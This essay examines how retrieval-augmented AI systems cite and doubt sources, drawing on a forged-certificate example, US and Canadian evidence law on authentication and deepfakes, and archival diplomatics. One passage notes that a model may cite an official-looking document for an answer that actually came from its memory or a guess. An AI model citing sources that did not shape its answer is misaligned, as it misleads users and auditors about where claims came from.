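# How AI systems that answer from retrieved documents should express doubt about their sources, and how auditors can check them

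## How AI systems answer from documents, and what can be doubted about a source

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers a question after receiving passages retrieved from a document collection or the web. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues and describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out. What a model learns from its training text, called its parametric memory, does not change after training ends. That text probably did not include a company's private files and certainly did not include yesterday's news. With RAG, the operator can update the documents without changing the model. The answer can also include citations, so a reader can look up where each claim is supposed to have come from.

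A citation is therefore a claim about provenance, meaning where a document or statement came from and what happened to it on the way. *PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A provenance claim is anything a system states or implies about where a claim came from. Provenance claims can be wrong in several ways.

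Suppose a buyer asks an AI system when a supplier's safety certificate expires. The system answers "30 June 2027" and cites a scanned letter from the regulator, but the link leads to a copy that a reseller posted on its own website.

### From the letter to the answer

Before the buyer asks anything, software collects documents and prepares them for search, which engineers call indexing. The operator indexes a company's own files, while a search engine has usually already indexed the open web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual routine, which converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and keeps headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. A scanned letter is only an image, and Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, warns that Claude cannot cite a scanned PDF with no extractable text. A program must first read the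 characters off the image, and the system then works from that program's reading of the letter.

Next the software cuts each document into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, also a developers' guide, gives a default passage length of up to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring passages share 400 tokens, so that a sentence near a cut appears whole in at least one of them. A one-page letter fits into a single passage, but a long inspection report is split across several, and the expiry date may end up in a different passage from the name of the factory it applies to.

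When a question arrives, a search program scores the passages against it. The program can count shared words, or it can turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are close. OpenAI gives the example of the question "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no keyword with the question but is the best match by meaning. Word matching works better for certificate numbers and proper names, so many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. OpenAI's search returns at most ten passages unless the developer asks for more. Some systems then use a second model to reorder the list.

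All of this scoring concerns relevance. A forged letter about the right certificate is exactly as relevant as a real one.

The system now assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive, from the question and the best passages. Anthropic's *Search results* specifies a format in which each passage has a title and a source. The source can be any stable string, such as a web address or an internal label that the developer made up. The format has no field for whether anyone has confirmed that the document is genuine or compared it with an original. Developers who use the related citations feature can attach a free-text note about a document, and the note in Anthropic's sample request is "This is a trustworthy document." The model receives such a note whether or not anyone has checked it.

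Finally, the model writes the answer and marks which passages support which sentences. In Google's version, a web citation contains an address, a title and two numbers marking where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. Anthropic's version also returns the text of the cited passage, copied from what the developer supplied. The buyer can then be fairly sure that the quoted words were in the passage, but can't tell from the citation how they got there.

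In many current systems, the model controls part of this sequence by choosing whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call such systems agentic. With Google's search tool, the model first decides whether a search would improve the answer, and it answers from memory if it decides no search is needed.

### Five questions about one date

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides RAG into retrieval, augmentation (adding what the search found to the model's input) and generation, each with its own trust problems. The buyer's problem may start before retrieval, on the reseller's website.

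A document is authentic if it is what it purports to be, written by the stated author on the stated date. A letter that appears to come from a regulator might not be authentic. Anyone with a copy of the regulator's letterhead can produce a letter that looks right on a screen, and a reseller with stock to sell has a motive to forge one.

A document has integrity if nobody has changed it since its author issued it. For example, the regulator may have written a genuine letter that gave the date as 30 June 2025, and somebody may have changed one digit since. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, a British press release of February 2026, the director of the parts trader AOG Technics did something similar when he doctored genuine airworthiness certificates on his home computer. His firm sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts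 with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. A doctored certificate also fails on authenticity once a seller passes it off as the manufacturer's own, but it is harder to spot than an entirely invented one because most of its content is real.

The standard integrity check for computer files is the hash value, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. NIST, the US standards institute, compares it to a fingerprint because it depends on everything in the file. Changing one digit of the date will almost certainly change the code. According to the official comments on a US rule of evidence, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2018), two files with different hash values are not identical, and two files with matching values are highly unlikely to differ. To use this check, the buyer needs a hash value of the original from somewhere other than the reseller. Because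 the check compares files rather than wording, two scans of the same sheet of paper will normally have different hash values. A matching hash value also doesn't show that a letter is genuine, since a forgery's hash value stays the same as long as nobody alters the file.

Source reliability is how likely the writer of a genuine document is to state the fact correctly. A regulator that issues the certificates itself should be close to the best source for the date, while one that repeats what a testing company reported is a step removed. Clerks also make typing errors. A letter can also become outdated. If the regulator wrote in 2024 and withdrew the certificate in 2026, the letter was right when written but is now misleading.

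A passage supports a claim that cites it if the passage, taken as true, backs the claim. Here, the passage must give 30 June 2027 as the expiry date of the certificate the answer describes. The date might instead be the deadline for the supplier's renewal application, or the expiry date of a certificate for another factory. The answer would then be wrong even though the letter was genuine, unaltered and correct.

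The claim origin is whatever produced the claim, either a retrieved passage or the model's memory. Tang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a source for an answer that was already in its memory. The model might have learned the date in training, from an old page of the supplier's website, and then cited the letter because it looked official. It might also have guessed the date, since certificates often run for a round number of years and end on the last day of a month. A citation is faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced the model to make it.

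The answers to these questions can vary independently. A forger who wants to be believed may well use the true date, so proof of forgery would leave the buyer without evidence of when the certificate expires, but it would not show that the date is wrong. Confirming that the documents are authentic also does not establish where the claim came from. *ProvenAI* (2026) addresses this problem with a method for measuring which documents shaped an answer. It describes how uncited passages can influence an answer's wording even when every retrieved document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system really retrieved. In the buyer's case, such a passage might come from a sales brochure that ranked just below the letter.

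The reseller complicates several of these questions. It did not write the letter, so its honesty has no bearing on whether the regulator knew the date, but it chose which letter to post and could have left out a later one. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rightly notes that a source with an interest in the matter is not necessarily false or malicious. The harm comes when the answer omits that interest and presents the evidence as independent, as "According to the regulator, 30 June 2027" does.

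### Why one confidence score is not enough

A system can convey doubt by printing a number next to its answer. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. A model that assigns a probability of 80% should be correct 80% of the time (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*), so if it attaches "80%" to a hundred expiry dates, about eighty of them should be right.

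Good calibration would be very useful to the buyer, but it describes the hundred answers as a group. Of the twenty wrong answers, some might rest on altered letters, some on misread passages and some on outdated memory, but all would carry the same "80%".

Blending several signals into one number makes this worse. *AB-RAG* (2026), a design for question answering, computes confidence as a weighted sum

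Conf = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃, cut off at 0 and 1,

where S₁ measures how sure the model is of its own words, S₂ how well the answer agrees with the evidence, and S₃ how cleanly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Give the three equal weights, for the sake of illustration. Signals of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 yield a confidence of 0.7, and so do signals of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. With the first set the buyer ought to reread the letter, because the answer agrees poorly with it. With the second the passage backs the answer well and the model is unsure for some other reason. Nor do the signals cover the whole list of doubts: a forged letter with the same wording as a real one would produce the same three numbers.

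Other scores measure only one thing, which makes them clearer, but readers can easily read too much into them. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool that compares an answer with reference texts and returns a "support score" between 0 and 1. Google Cloud calls the reference texts "facts", whatever they contain. If the reseller's letter is supplied as a fact, the buyer's answer should score close to 1, even if the letter is forged. Developers can also label each text with an author, which affects the score. In Google's example, a text labelled as Wikipedia's gives stronger support to a sentence that cites Wikipedia for Toronto being the capital of Ontario than to one that cites the Government of Ontario. But the developer supplies the label, so if the developer has entered the regulator as the letter's author, "the regulator states that the certificate expires on 30 June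 2027" will also pass as well grounded. Google Cloud describes the score as an indication of the response's overall accuracy, but it can be one only where the reference texts are true.

Google's Gemini models also used to return a confidence score for each citation. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* defines the score as confidence that the reference supports the claim, so it too measured only support. The field is empty from Gemini 2.5 onward.

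The buyer needs to know which doubt applies because each calls for a different remedy.

| Doubt | In the buyer's case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the regulator write this letter? | Asking the regulator, or finding the certificate in its public register |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the letter since? | Comparing it with the regulator's own copy |
| Source reliability | Did the regulator have the date right, and does it still hold? | A later record, or one from somebody with independent knowledge |
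| Support | Does the passage give this date as the expiry of this certificate? | Rereading the passage and correcting the answer |
| Claim origin | Did the date come from the passage? | Asking the system again with the letter removed or its date changed |

The operator can check support and claim origin in seconds without contacting anyone, but checking authenticity usually requires someone outside the system. The AOG fraud ended after one airline asked Safran, the supposed manufacturer, about one part, and Safran identified the certificate as fake.

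RAG systems usually respond to low confidence by searching again, which helps when they have found too little but can do harm when the problem is a suspected forgery. A second search may find the same scan on three more resellers' sites, and the copies will look like confirmation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between missing knowledge, which calls for more retrieval, and a conflict between a document and the model's memory, which calls for comparison or for passing the matter to a person.

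### Expressing doubt and checking it

*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), the summary of a project on AI tools for intelligence analysts, observes that current RAG systems often cannot rigorously evaluate the uncertainty in their sources and outputs, or communicate it openly. A good answer for the buyer would give the date, state the most important doubt and how much it matters, and be short enough that somebody reads it. To produce such an answer, a system needs a record of what happened to the letter, a way to calculate what that record implies for the date, and wording that readers understand as intended.

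The other question is how an auditor who did not build the system, and has no reason to trust it, could check what it states about its sources. Citations are weak evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the retrieval products of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four attach sources to answers, but none offers cryptographic proof of where the documents came from. The model generates the citations, and nothing in them would reveal tampering. Better wording for doubt gives the auditor more to check. If a system displays "confirmed with the regulator" beside a date, it makes another claim about provenance, and the auditor needs a way to find out whether anyone asked the regulator.

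## How courts decide whether a document is genuine

Suppose the buyer orders the goods, learns that the safety certificate had already lapsed, and sues the reseller. The reseller offers the regulator's letter in its defence, and the buyer suspects a forgery. In a US federal court, the reseller would be the proponent, the party that offers an item as evidence, and the buyer would be the opponent. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the proponent to authenticate the item, which means producing enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims it is.

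The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the regulator wrote the letter. The jury then decides whether the regulator did. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, describes the standard as low. In most other disputes over whether to admit evidence, Rule 104(a) requires the judge herself to find the necessary facts more likely than not. Both tests use a 50% threshold, but only Rule 104(a) applies it to the judge's own view. A judge who puts the chance that the letter is real at 30% should still accept it as authenticated if a reasonable juror could put it above 50%.

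Authentication affects admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider an item at all. An item's weight is how much the jury then relies on it. After losing the argument over admissibility, the buyer can still tell the jury that the regulator's register lists a different date, or call an expert to dispute the signature.

### Ways to authenticate a letter

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of ways to meet the standard, so a proponent may use others. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the official who signed the letter. An expert or the jury can compare the letter with a specimen that the court already accepts as genuine. The proponent can also point to distinctive characteristics, such as a file number that only the regulator and the supplier knew. For a public record, the proponent need only show that it came from the office that keeps such records.

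Comparing a document with genuine specimens can provide strong evidence of forgery. Thomas Vitrano was serving 30 years for possessing a firearm when he produced a certificate that would have removed an old conviction from the calculation of his sentence. According to *United States v. Vitrano*, a 2014 appeals court opinion that FindLaw reproduces, the certificate differed from valid ones in printing method, formatting, font size and paper type, although he had covered his copy in Scotch tape to frustrate testing. A RAG system that works from the text of a scanned letter would lose almost all of that information before the text reached the model.

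Under Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An operator could authenticate a saved web page this way by explaining how its software fetches pages and showing that the saved copies match what the websites displayed. That would prove what was on the reseller's website, but not who wrote the letter.

Rule 902 makes some items self-authenticating, so no witness is needed to show they are genuine. These include newspapers and public documents that bear an official seal and signature. Since December 2017, the rule has also covered two kinds of electronic evidence. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that data copied from a device or file match the original,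 usually because the hash values match. The party offering either kind must notify the opponent before trial and let them inspect the record and the certificate.

These certificates can establish that a document is authentic without settling who put the information in it. In an example from the official note to Rule 902(13), a plaintiff offers a printout of a defamatory web page with a certificate describing how somebody retrieved it. Even if the certificate establishes that the page is authentic, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Under the note to Rule 902(14), a defendant may likewise dispute who placed the information on a copied hard drive.

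In the buyer's case, a matching hash value would make it almost certain that the scan did not change between the reseller's website and the operator's index. It would not show who wrote the letter, whether anyone edited it before the reseller posted it, or whether the date is right.

### Chain of custody

If no hash value of the original exists, courts look at the chain of custody, which is the sequence of people who held the item between the event in question and the trial. According to the *Vitrano* opinion, the government must show that an exhibit is in "substantially the same condition" as at the time of the crime.

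After the court rejected Vitrano's certificate, prosecutors charged him with perjury and with threatening a witness. Their evidence included two phone calls he had made from prison to his business partner. A prison lieutenant testified that he had told a technician to search for calls made with Vitrano's personal code, which the phone system protected with voice recognition. The technician gave the recordings to the lieutenant, who copied 27 calls onto two CDs and gave the CDs to a federal agent. The agent used them to make the trial exhibit. The technician never testified, and Vitrano argued that the chain of custody was defective without the investigating officers' testimony.

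The court ruled against him, applying the presumption of regularity, under which judges assume that officials did not tamper with evidence in their custody unless something suggests that they did. It added that gaps in the chain of custody affect the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. The Supreme Court had taken the same position in the first footnote of *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), which held that a defendant was entitled to cross-examine the laboratory analysts whose sworn certificates identified a substance as cocaine. The dissenters feared that everyone who had touched the sample would now have to appear in court. In the footnote, the Court answered that prosecutors must establish the chain but may choose which steps are important enough to prove, and that gaps "normally" go to weight. If prosecutors use someone's testimony about a step, that person must testify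 live if the defendant objects.

"Normally" allows exceptions. An exhibit also fails Rule 901(a) if a gap is so large that no reasonable jury could conclude that the exhibit is the original item.

Vitrano also made a hearsay argument, complaining that he could not cross-examine the technician. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. The court replied that he had not identified any statement by the technician. Copying a recording is an act, whereas the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* were statements that a powder was cocaine.

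The regulator's letter raises questions of both authentication and hearsay. Authentication concerns whether the regulator wrote it. If the reseller offers the letter to prove that the certificate was valid until June 2027, it is also hearsay, and the reseller needs an exception such as the one for public records. If the reseller offers it only to show that the buyer had received a letter giving that date, it is not hearsay, because it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the date is correct. The hearsay rules are the closest thing in this part of the law to a test of source reliability, but they are a rough one. They depend mainly on whether the opponent can question the person who made the statement, so they can exclude a careful observer's note and admit a careless witness's testimony.

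### A Canadian comparison

Canada's federal evidence statute requires similarly little evidence that an electronic document is what it purports to be. It treats the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the document as a separate question. Without evidence to the contrary, a court presumes that integrity if the computer was working properly, if the opposing party stored the document, or if an outsider stored it in the ordinary course of business and not under the control of the party offering it. The last two conditions depend on who had an interest in changing the document. A reseller that relied on a letter from its own server could meet neither and would have to show that the server was working properly.

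*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises, for defendants and their lawyers, the Council's new guidance to judges. The guidance, which is not binding, warns about both fake evidence and genuine evidence that a party falsely calls fake. In one case it cites, *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police camera footage was a deepfake. Ontario may soon go further. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November 2026.

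### New US rules for AI evidence

The US committee has studied AI since 2023 and treated it as two problems. One is evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system but that may be unreliable. The other is evidence that an AI system may have fabricated.

Proposed Rule 707 addresses the first. If a party offers AI output without an expert, and the output would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, the party must show that it meets the reliability standards for experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule might apply if the buyer offered the AI system's answer, rather than the letter, as proof of the date. In its explanatory note, the committee treats proof of authenticity as far from enough for such output, whether the party provides a certificate under Rule 902(13) or meets Rule 901(b)(9).

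The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which followed a meeting on May 2, recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment, and the rule was published that August. The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline of February 16, 2026. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then revised the draft so that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

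Draft Rule 901(c) addresses fabrication. A version that the committee considered on November 8, 2024, covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The 2026 draft covers only items that a party claims generative AI fabricated, in whole or in part. It has two steps:

1. The opponent must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the item is a fabrication. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
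2. If the opponent succeeds, the burden shifts. The judge may admit the item only if the proponent persuades her that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step replaces the low standard of Rule 901(a) with the stricter one of Rule 104(a). Under the current rules, a witness who recognises the people in a video can usually get it before a jury. According to the draft note, such a witness would not ordinarily be enough once the burden has shifted, because someone who knows the people may still mistake a good fake for a real video. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, described two cases. In a Virginia federal case, a witness's testimony was enough despite a credible challenge. In a New York appeal, the court excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the court had changed the burden of proof. Both results would have been different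 under Capra's draft. Audrey Mitchell, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, also finds the few existing decisions strikingly inconsistent.

At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, argued that deepfakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that jurors find recordings hard to disregard. Other members replied that judges have long handled forgeries and that offering a fake in court is a crime. The Department of Justice feared that the rule would encourage challenges and delay trials. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, also raised the problem that seems hardest to me.

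Capra said that even if fakes become undetectable, signs outside the item, such as the device it came from, could be enough for an opponent to take the first step in challenging it.

The committee also had a survey of federal trial judges. Of the 931 who responded, 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Fakes that nobody questioned are not included. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to another person's indictment. The court never ruled on whether the recordings were authentic, and the committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

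The committee postponed both rules in May and arranged for experts to discuss them in the autumn. At its meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Brinsa fairly treats this as a prediction, not proof, though Anderson knows the field from her work on content provenance. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Furman had said in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer, so a draft published in summer 2027 would probably not take effect until December 2029.

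### What an AI system could borrow

A RAG system could copy the courts' division between admissibility and weight by adding two steps that ordinary relevance scoring lacks. Software would first decide whether a passage may enter the prompt, and the system would then give less weight to admitted passages with weaker evidence of their origin.

Rule 901(a) requires a proponent to show that an item is what the proponent claims it is, so a narrower claim needs less proof. An operator can't easily show that the passage is "a letter from the regulator", but it can show that the passage is "a scan that the reseller's website displayed on December 4", because it knows how its own software fetched the page. The second label is the better default because it makes clear to the model and the reader that the scanned letter may not have come from the regulator.

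The law gives less guidance on how much to discount a doubtful source, since jurors receive no formula for weighing evidence. A system may not need a threshold as well as a discount, because a perfect judge of evidence could admit everything and give a suspicious letter almost no weight. Courts exclude some evidence because they doubt that jurors will discount it enough. *Deepfakes in Court*, an essay on the University of Chicago Legal Forum's website, proposes that judges leave disputed authenticity to a jury only after considering whether the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the item's value as evidence. Whether a RAG system needs a threshold similarly depends on whether the model discounts weak sources properly, which is an empirical question.

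The larger objection is that a low threshold works in court because an opponent with a reason to look for faults then has months to prepare and can cross-examine witnesses. Even in court, an objection has no effect if nobody raises it in time. Vitrano argued in his last brief that the prosecution had not properly authenticated the calls, but the court refused to consider the point because he had left it out of his first brief. When the buyer types a question, nobody challenges the documents the system retrieves. A system that applied only Rule 901(a) would admit the reseller's letter because of its letterhead and file number, which are the features a forger would copy.

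Draft Rule 901(c) is a better model. Most passages would be accepted on light evidence that they are genuine, and specific warning signs would trigger a stricter test. A program could take the opposing party's role by looking for those signs. Brinsa reports that Capra has proposed a list of eight for the draft note, including inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. A person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the item itself, as Brinsa points out, but a program can check several of the others.

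The program would need a rule for when to challenge a document, however. Almost every scan on the web lacks an original file and has a gap in its custody, so a system that treated either as sufficient would challenge nearly everything. A contradictory entry in the regulator's register should be enough by itself. A missing original might count only alongside another sign, such as an unexplained edit. There is also no reason to copy the draft's restriction to generative AI. The AOG Technics director altered real certificates on a home computer, and a false date does a buyer the same harm whether it was made with generative AI or ordinary editing software.

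An automated opponent would still lack private knowledge. A man who appears in a fabricated video knows that he was not there, and the regulator knows whether it sent the letter. The supposed author is therefore the best stand-in for an opponent. If the regulator has a public register, a system can check it in seconds, but there may be nobody to ask about a private letter or an anonymous report.

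Cross-examination is harder to replace. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests what a court might examine when it cannot question a machine: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. An operator could do much of this before a query arrives, for example by testing its checks on a mixture of genuine and forged letters and publishing the error rates. But error rates don't show what is wrong with a particular letter, as cross-examination can. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defence lawyers, raises a similar concern in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine.

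Time for checking documents is easier to find. Lawyers prepare Rule 902 certificates before trial, and an operator could likewise check important documents when it indexes them, so that the system only has to look up the result when it receives a query. Pages fetched during the query will not have been checked this way, and the system can disclose that in its answer. Some users can also wait for a check. For example, a buyer about to order ten thousand parts would probably accept a day's delay while somebody phones the regulator.

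If the stricter test fails, a court must exclude the item. An AI system can instead report that the reseller has posted such a letter, explain that it could not confirm the letter with the regulator, and avoid presenting the date as established. Like a court, it should also require a specific reason for doubt. According to the draft note to Rule 901(c), judges can already stop a lawyer from arguing, without foundation, that nobody can believe anything they see. A warning under every answer that sources may be inaccurate has much the same defect, because it gives the buyer no reason to doubt this letter more than any other.

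The presumption of regularity transfers least well. It covers officials who have a duty to preserve evidence, and it does not hold when there are signs of tampering. A document that the system downloads directly from the regulator's website might deserve a similar presumption, but the reseller's copy does not. A list of trusted publishers would work like Rule 902's list of public bodies and would also need updating. Rule 902 does not name Native American tribes among the governments whose sealed records need no outside proof that they are genuine, and in some recent cases prosecutors have failed to prove facts that tribal records could have shown. In May 2026 the committee proposed adding the tribes. An unlisted publisher may be reliable, so absence from the list should lead to a further check, not exclusion.

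Operators may also want auditors to presume that their software stored and copied each document correctly. The Canadian statute suggests a reason for caution, since two of its three routes to a presumption of integrity apply only if someone other than the party relying on the document stored it. An operator defending its own citations is in the same position as the reseller, so it should have to show that its system was working properly, using records it could not have changed without detection.

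## How archivists and historians judge a source

Historians usually have to judge a document from the document itself, the records that survive beside it and other accounts of the same events. They can't question the person who kept it, as a court can, because the author and everyone who handled it may have been dead for centuries. A RAG system is in a similar position when it retrieves a page that nobody has vouched for.

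### Testing a document by its form

Scholars developed diplomatics, the study of how official documents were produced and what form they took, to detect forgeries. Luciana Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, describes an ancient legal principle that a document was authentic because a temple, public office or archive held it. Forgers exploited this principle by getting their forgeries into those places. A RAG system that treats every file on a government website as authentic has the same weakness if the public can upload files there.

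In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published rules for testing old parchments and used them to conclude that a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I was forged. Duranti considers this conclusion an error. It discredited all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived there, replied in 1681 with *De Re Diplomatica*, the book that founded diplomatics. He sorted about two hundred documents into categories and compared their material, ink, script, language, punctuation, abbreviations, set phrases, signatures and seals.

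The comparison works because clerks in a royal writing office learned the same script and used the same opening and closing phrases. A forger two centuries later would have to know all of their habits and suppress his own. But the examiner needs genuine specimens from the same office and period, and must know which irregularities don't indicate forgery. In the nineteenth century, Julius Ficker noticed that some documents gave a date and a place that did not match. He reasoned that a ruler could make a decision at one time and a clerk could write it down at another. A regulator's letter might likewise carry a later date than the decision it reports.

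Duranti restricts diplomatics to documents people produce in practical business, because private writers follow rules less strictly. The method therefore suits certificates, invoices and court filings better than forum posts, which have little official form to test.

### Reliable, authentic and accurate

Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, later applied these ideas to digital records. Her 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* separates two properties that people often confuse, authenticity and reliability. Authenticity, in her usage, includes integrity. A record is reliable if people can treat it as the fact it records. For example, a reliable certificate of citizenship can stand in for the fact that somebody is a citizen.

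In Duranti's account, a record's reliability depends only on whether it is complete and how tightly the organisation controlled its creation. A complete record has all the elements that its type requires, usually including a date and a signature. The organisation controls a record's creation through rules about who may sign, who else must record the same fact and where the record goes next. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager emails directly to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the first and ought to verify the second.

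Later authentication cannot make a record more reliable than it was at the start. If nobody controlled how an email was created, an electronic seal or time stamp proves only that it is still the same email. A copy can be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and the official procedure gave the transcripts an authority that the originals lacked.

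Accuracy is a third property. The *trustworthiness* entry in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a later stage of Duranti's research, defines a trustworthy record as one that is accurate, reliable and authentic. A record is accurate if the data in it are correct, precise and free of error. If an authorised clerk follows the full procedure but types 2027 instead of 2025, the letter is authentic and, in Duranti's sense, reliable, but inaccurate.

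Duranti's "reliability" therefore describes how an organisation made a record, whereas source reliability concerns whether the author gets the facts right. Good procedures are a reason to expect correct statements, but a record can have either without the other. An experienced engineer's unsigned notes may be right nine times out of ten and still fail Duranti's test. A ministry with strict procedures may publish figures that its staff know to be false. If a RAG system stores a "reliability" score, its operator should specify which of the two it measures.

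Duranti's 1989 article also describes medieval forgeries with true contents. Landowners who had lost their documents in fires and wars could not prove their rights, so some wrote replacements with the same content and counterfeited the signatures and seals.

### When archivists presume a digital record is authentic

Archivists traditionally presumed a record was authentic if the organisation holding it relied on it in ordinary business. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) argues that digital records need more evidence, because saving, retrieving or migrating a file can change it. InterPARES, an international research project that Duranti directed, based the requirements on more than thirty case studies, including studies of systems for patents, accounts and student registration.

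The requirements cover a record's identity, meaning the attributes that distinguish it from every other record, and its integrity. An archive that is about to take in records looks for eight kinds of evidence about the organisation that created them:

| Requirement | What the archive looks for |
|---|---|
| A.1 Attributes | The author, addressee, dates, subject, related records, attachments, responsible offices and later changes are explicit and stay linked to the record |
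| A.2 Access | Only authorised staff could create, change, move or destroy records |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | The organisation had procedures to prevent, discover and correct both, such as backups |
| A.4 Technology | Procedures protected the records when storage media decayed or software changed |
| A.5 Form | The organisation had set the form that each type of record should take |
| A.6 Authentication | Where records needed authentication, rules specified which ones, by whom and how |
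| A.7 Official copy | Where several copies existed, a procedure identified the authoritative one |
| A.8 Transfer | The necessary documentation left the live system together with the records |

The more of the eight requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption. An archive therefore doesn't have to reject a record because one requirement is unmet. If the presumption is too weak, the archivist can try to verify the record by comparing it with copies elsewhere, checking a register of incoming and outgoing mail, studying audit trails or asking a trusted third party.

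An archive that issues copies must itself meet every requirement in a second set. It must maintain unbroken custody and security controls, and reproduce records without changing their content. It must also document who made the copy and when, how copying affected the record's form, and how the record has changed since its creation.

InterPARES uses a looser test of integrity than a matching hash value. A record passes if the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered, even if some of the underlying data have changed. A plain-text copy of an email can pass if it shows the author, recipients, date and content, whereas a copy of a map has to keep its colours. Converting the regulator's letter or an inspection table to text would change its hash value. By the InterPARES test, the letter might still keep its integrity, but the table might not if its figures lose their column headings.

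Most RAG operators could not meet the first set of requirements for a document they found on the web, because nearly all the evidence is inside the publisher's systems. InterPARES warns elsewhere that controls on a record are effective only within the system that applies them and are at risk once somebody takes the record out. Downloading a page takes it out of the publisher's system.

### Neighbouring records and unbroken custody

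Archivists use "provenance" in a narrower sense than computer scientists do. Under the principle of provenance, an archive keeps the records of one person or organisation together and separate from anyone else's. This preserves what InterPARES calls the archival bond, the relationship between a record and the others that belong to the same activity.

The file holding the regulator's letter should also contain the supplier's application, an inspection report and perhaps a receipt for the fee, and the regulator's mail register should list the letter. To forge the letter convincingly, someone would have to produce several consistent documents and get them into the regulator's files. The file also helps a reader interpret a genuine letter, because it may contain a later notice withdrawing the certificate. InterPARES found that many of the systems it studied did not record this bond.

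Hilary Jenkinson, of the Public Record Office in London, made the classic case for custody in his 1922 manual of archive administration. Officials write records to get business done, he argued, so they have no reason to mislead the historians who read them much later. Historians benefit from this only if nobody has interfered with the records since, and the evidence for that is an unbroken line of responsible custodians. Jenkinson was stricter than the courts, which usually treat a gap in custody as a reason to give an item less weight. He also wanted the offices that created the records, not archivists, to choose what to destroy, since an archivist who chose would be shaping the evidence.

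That became impractical as governments produced more paper than anyone could store. Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, argued in the 1950s that archivists had to select. Later archivists, including Terry Cook in Canada and Eric Ketelaar in the Netherlands, objected to the idea that an archivist could be a neutral custodian. Someone who decides what to keep, how to arrange it and how to describe it influences what later readers can find out. Digitisation adds another round of selection, and an archive's RAG system can search only what staff chose to scan. Frances Corry's 2026 article *Can AI Provenance Inform Archival Provenance?*, announced in Pitt SCI's *New Open-Access Article* (2026), asks whether archives could become more open with their users by borrowing AI researchers' methods for documenting training data.

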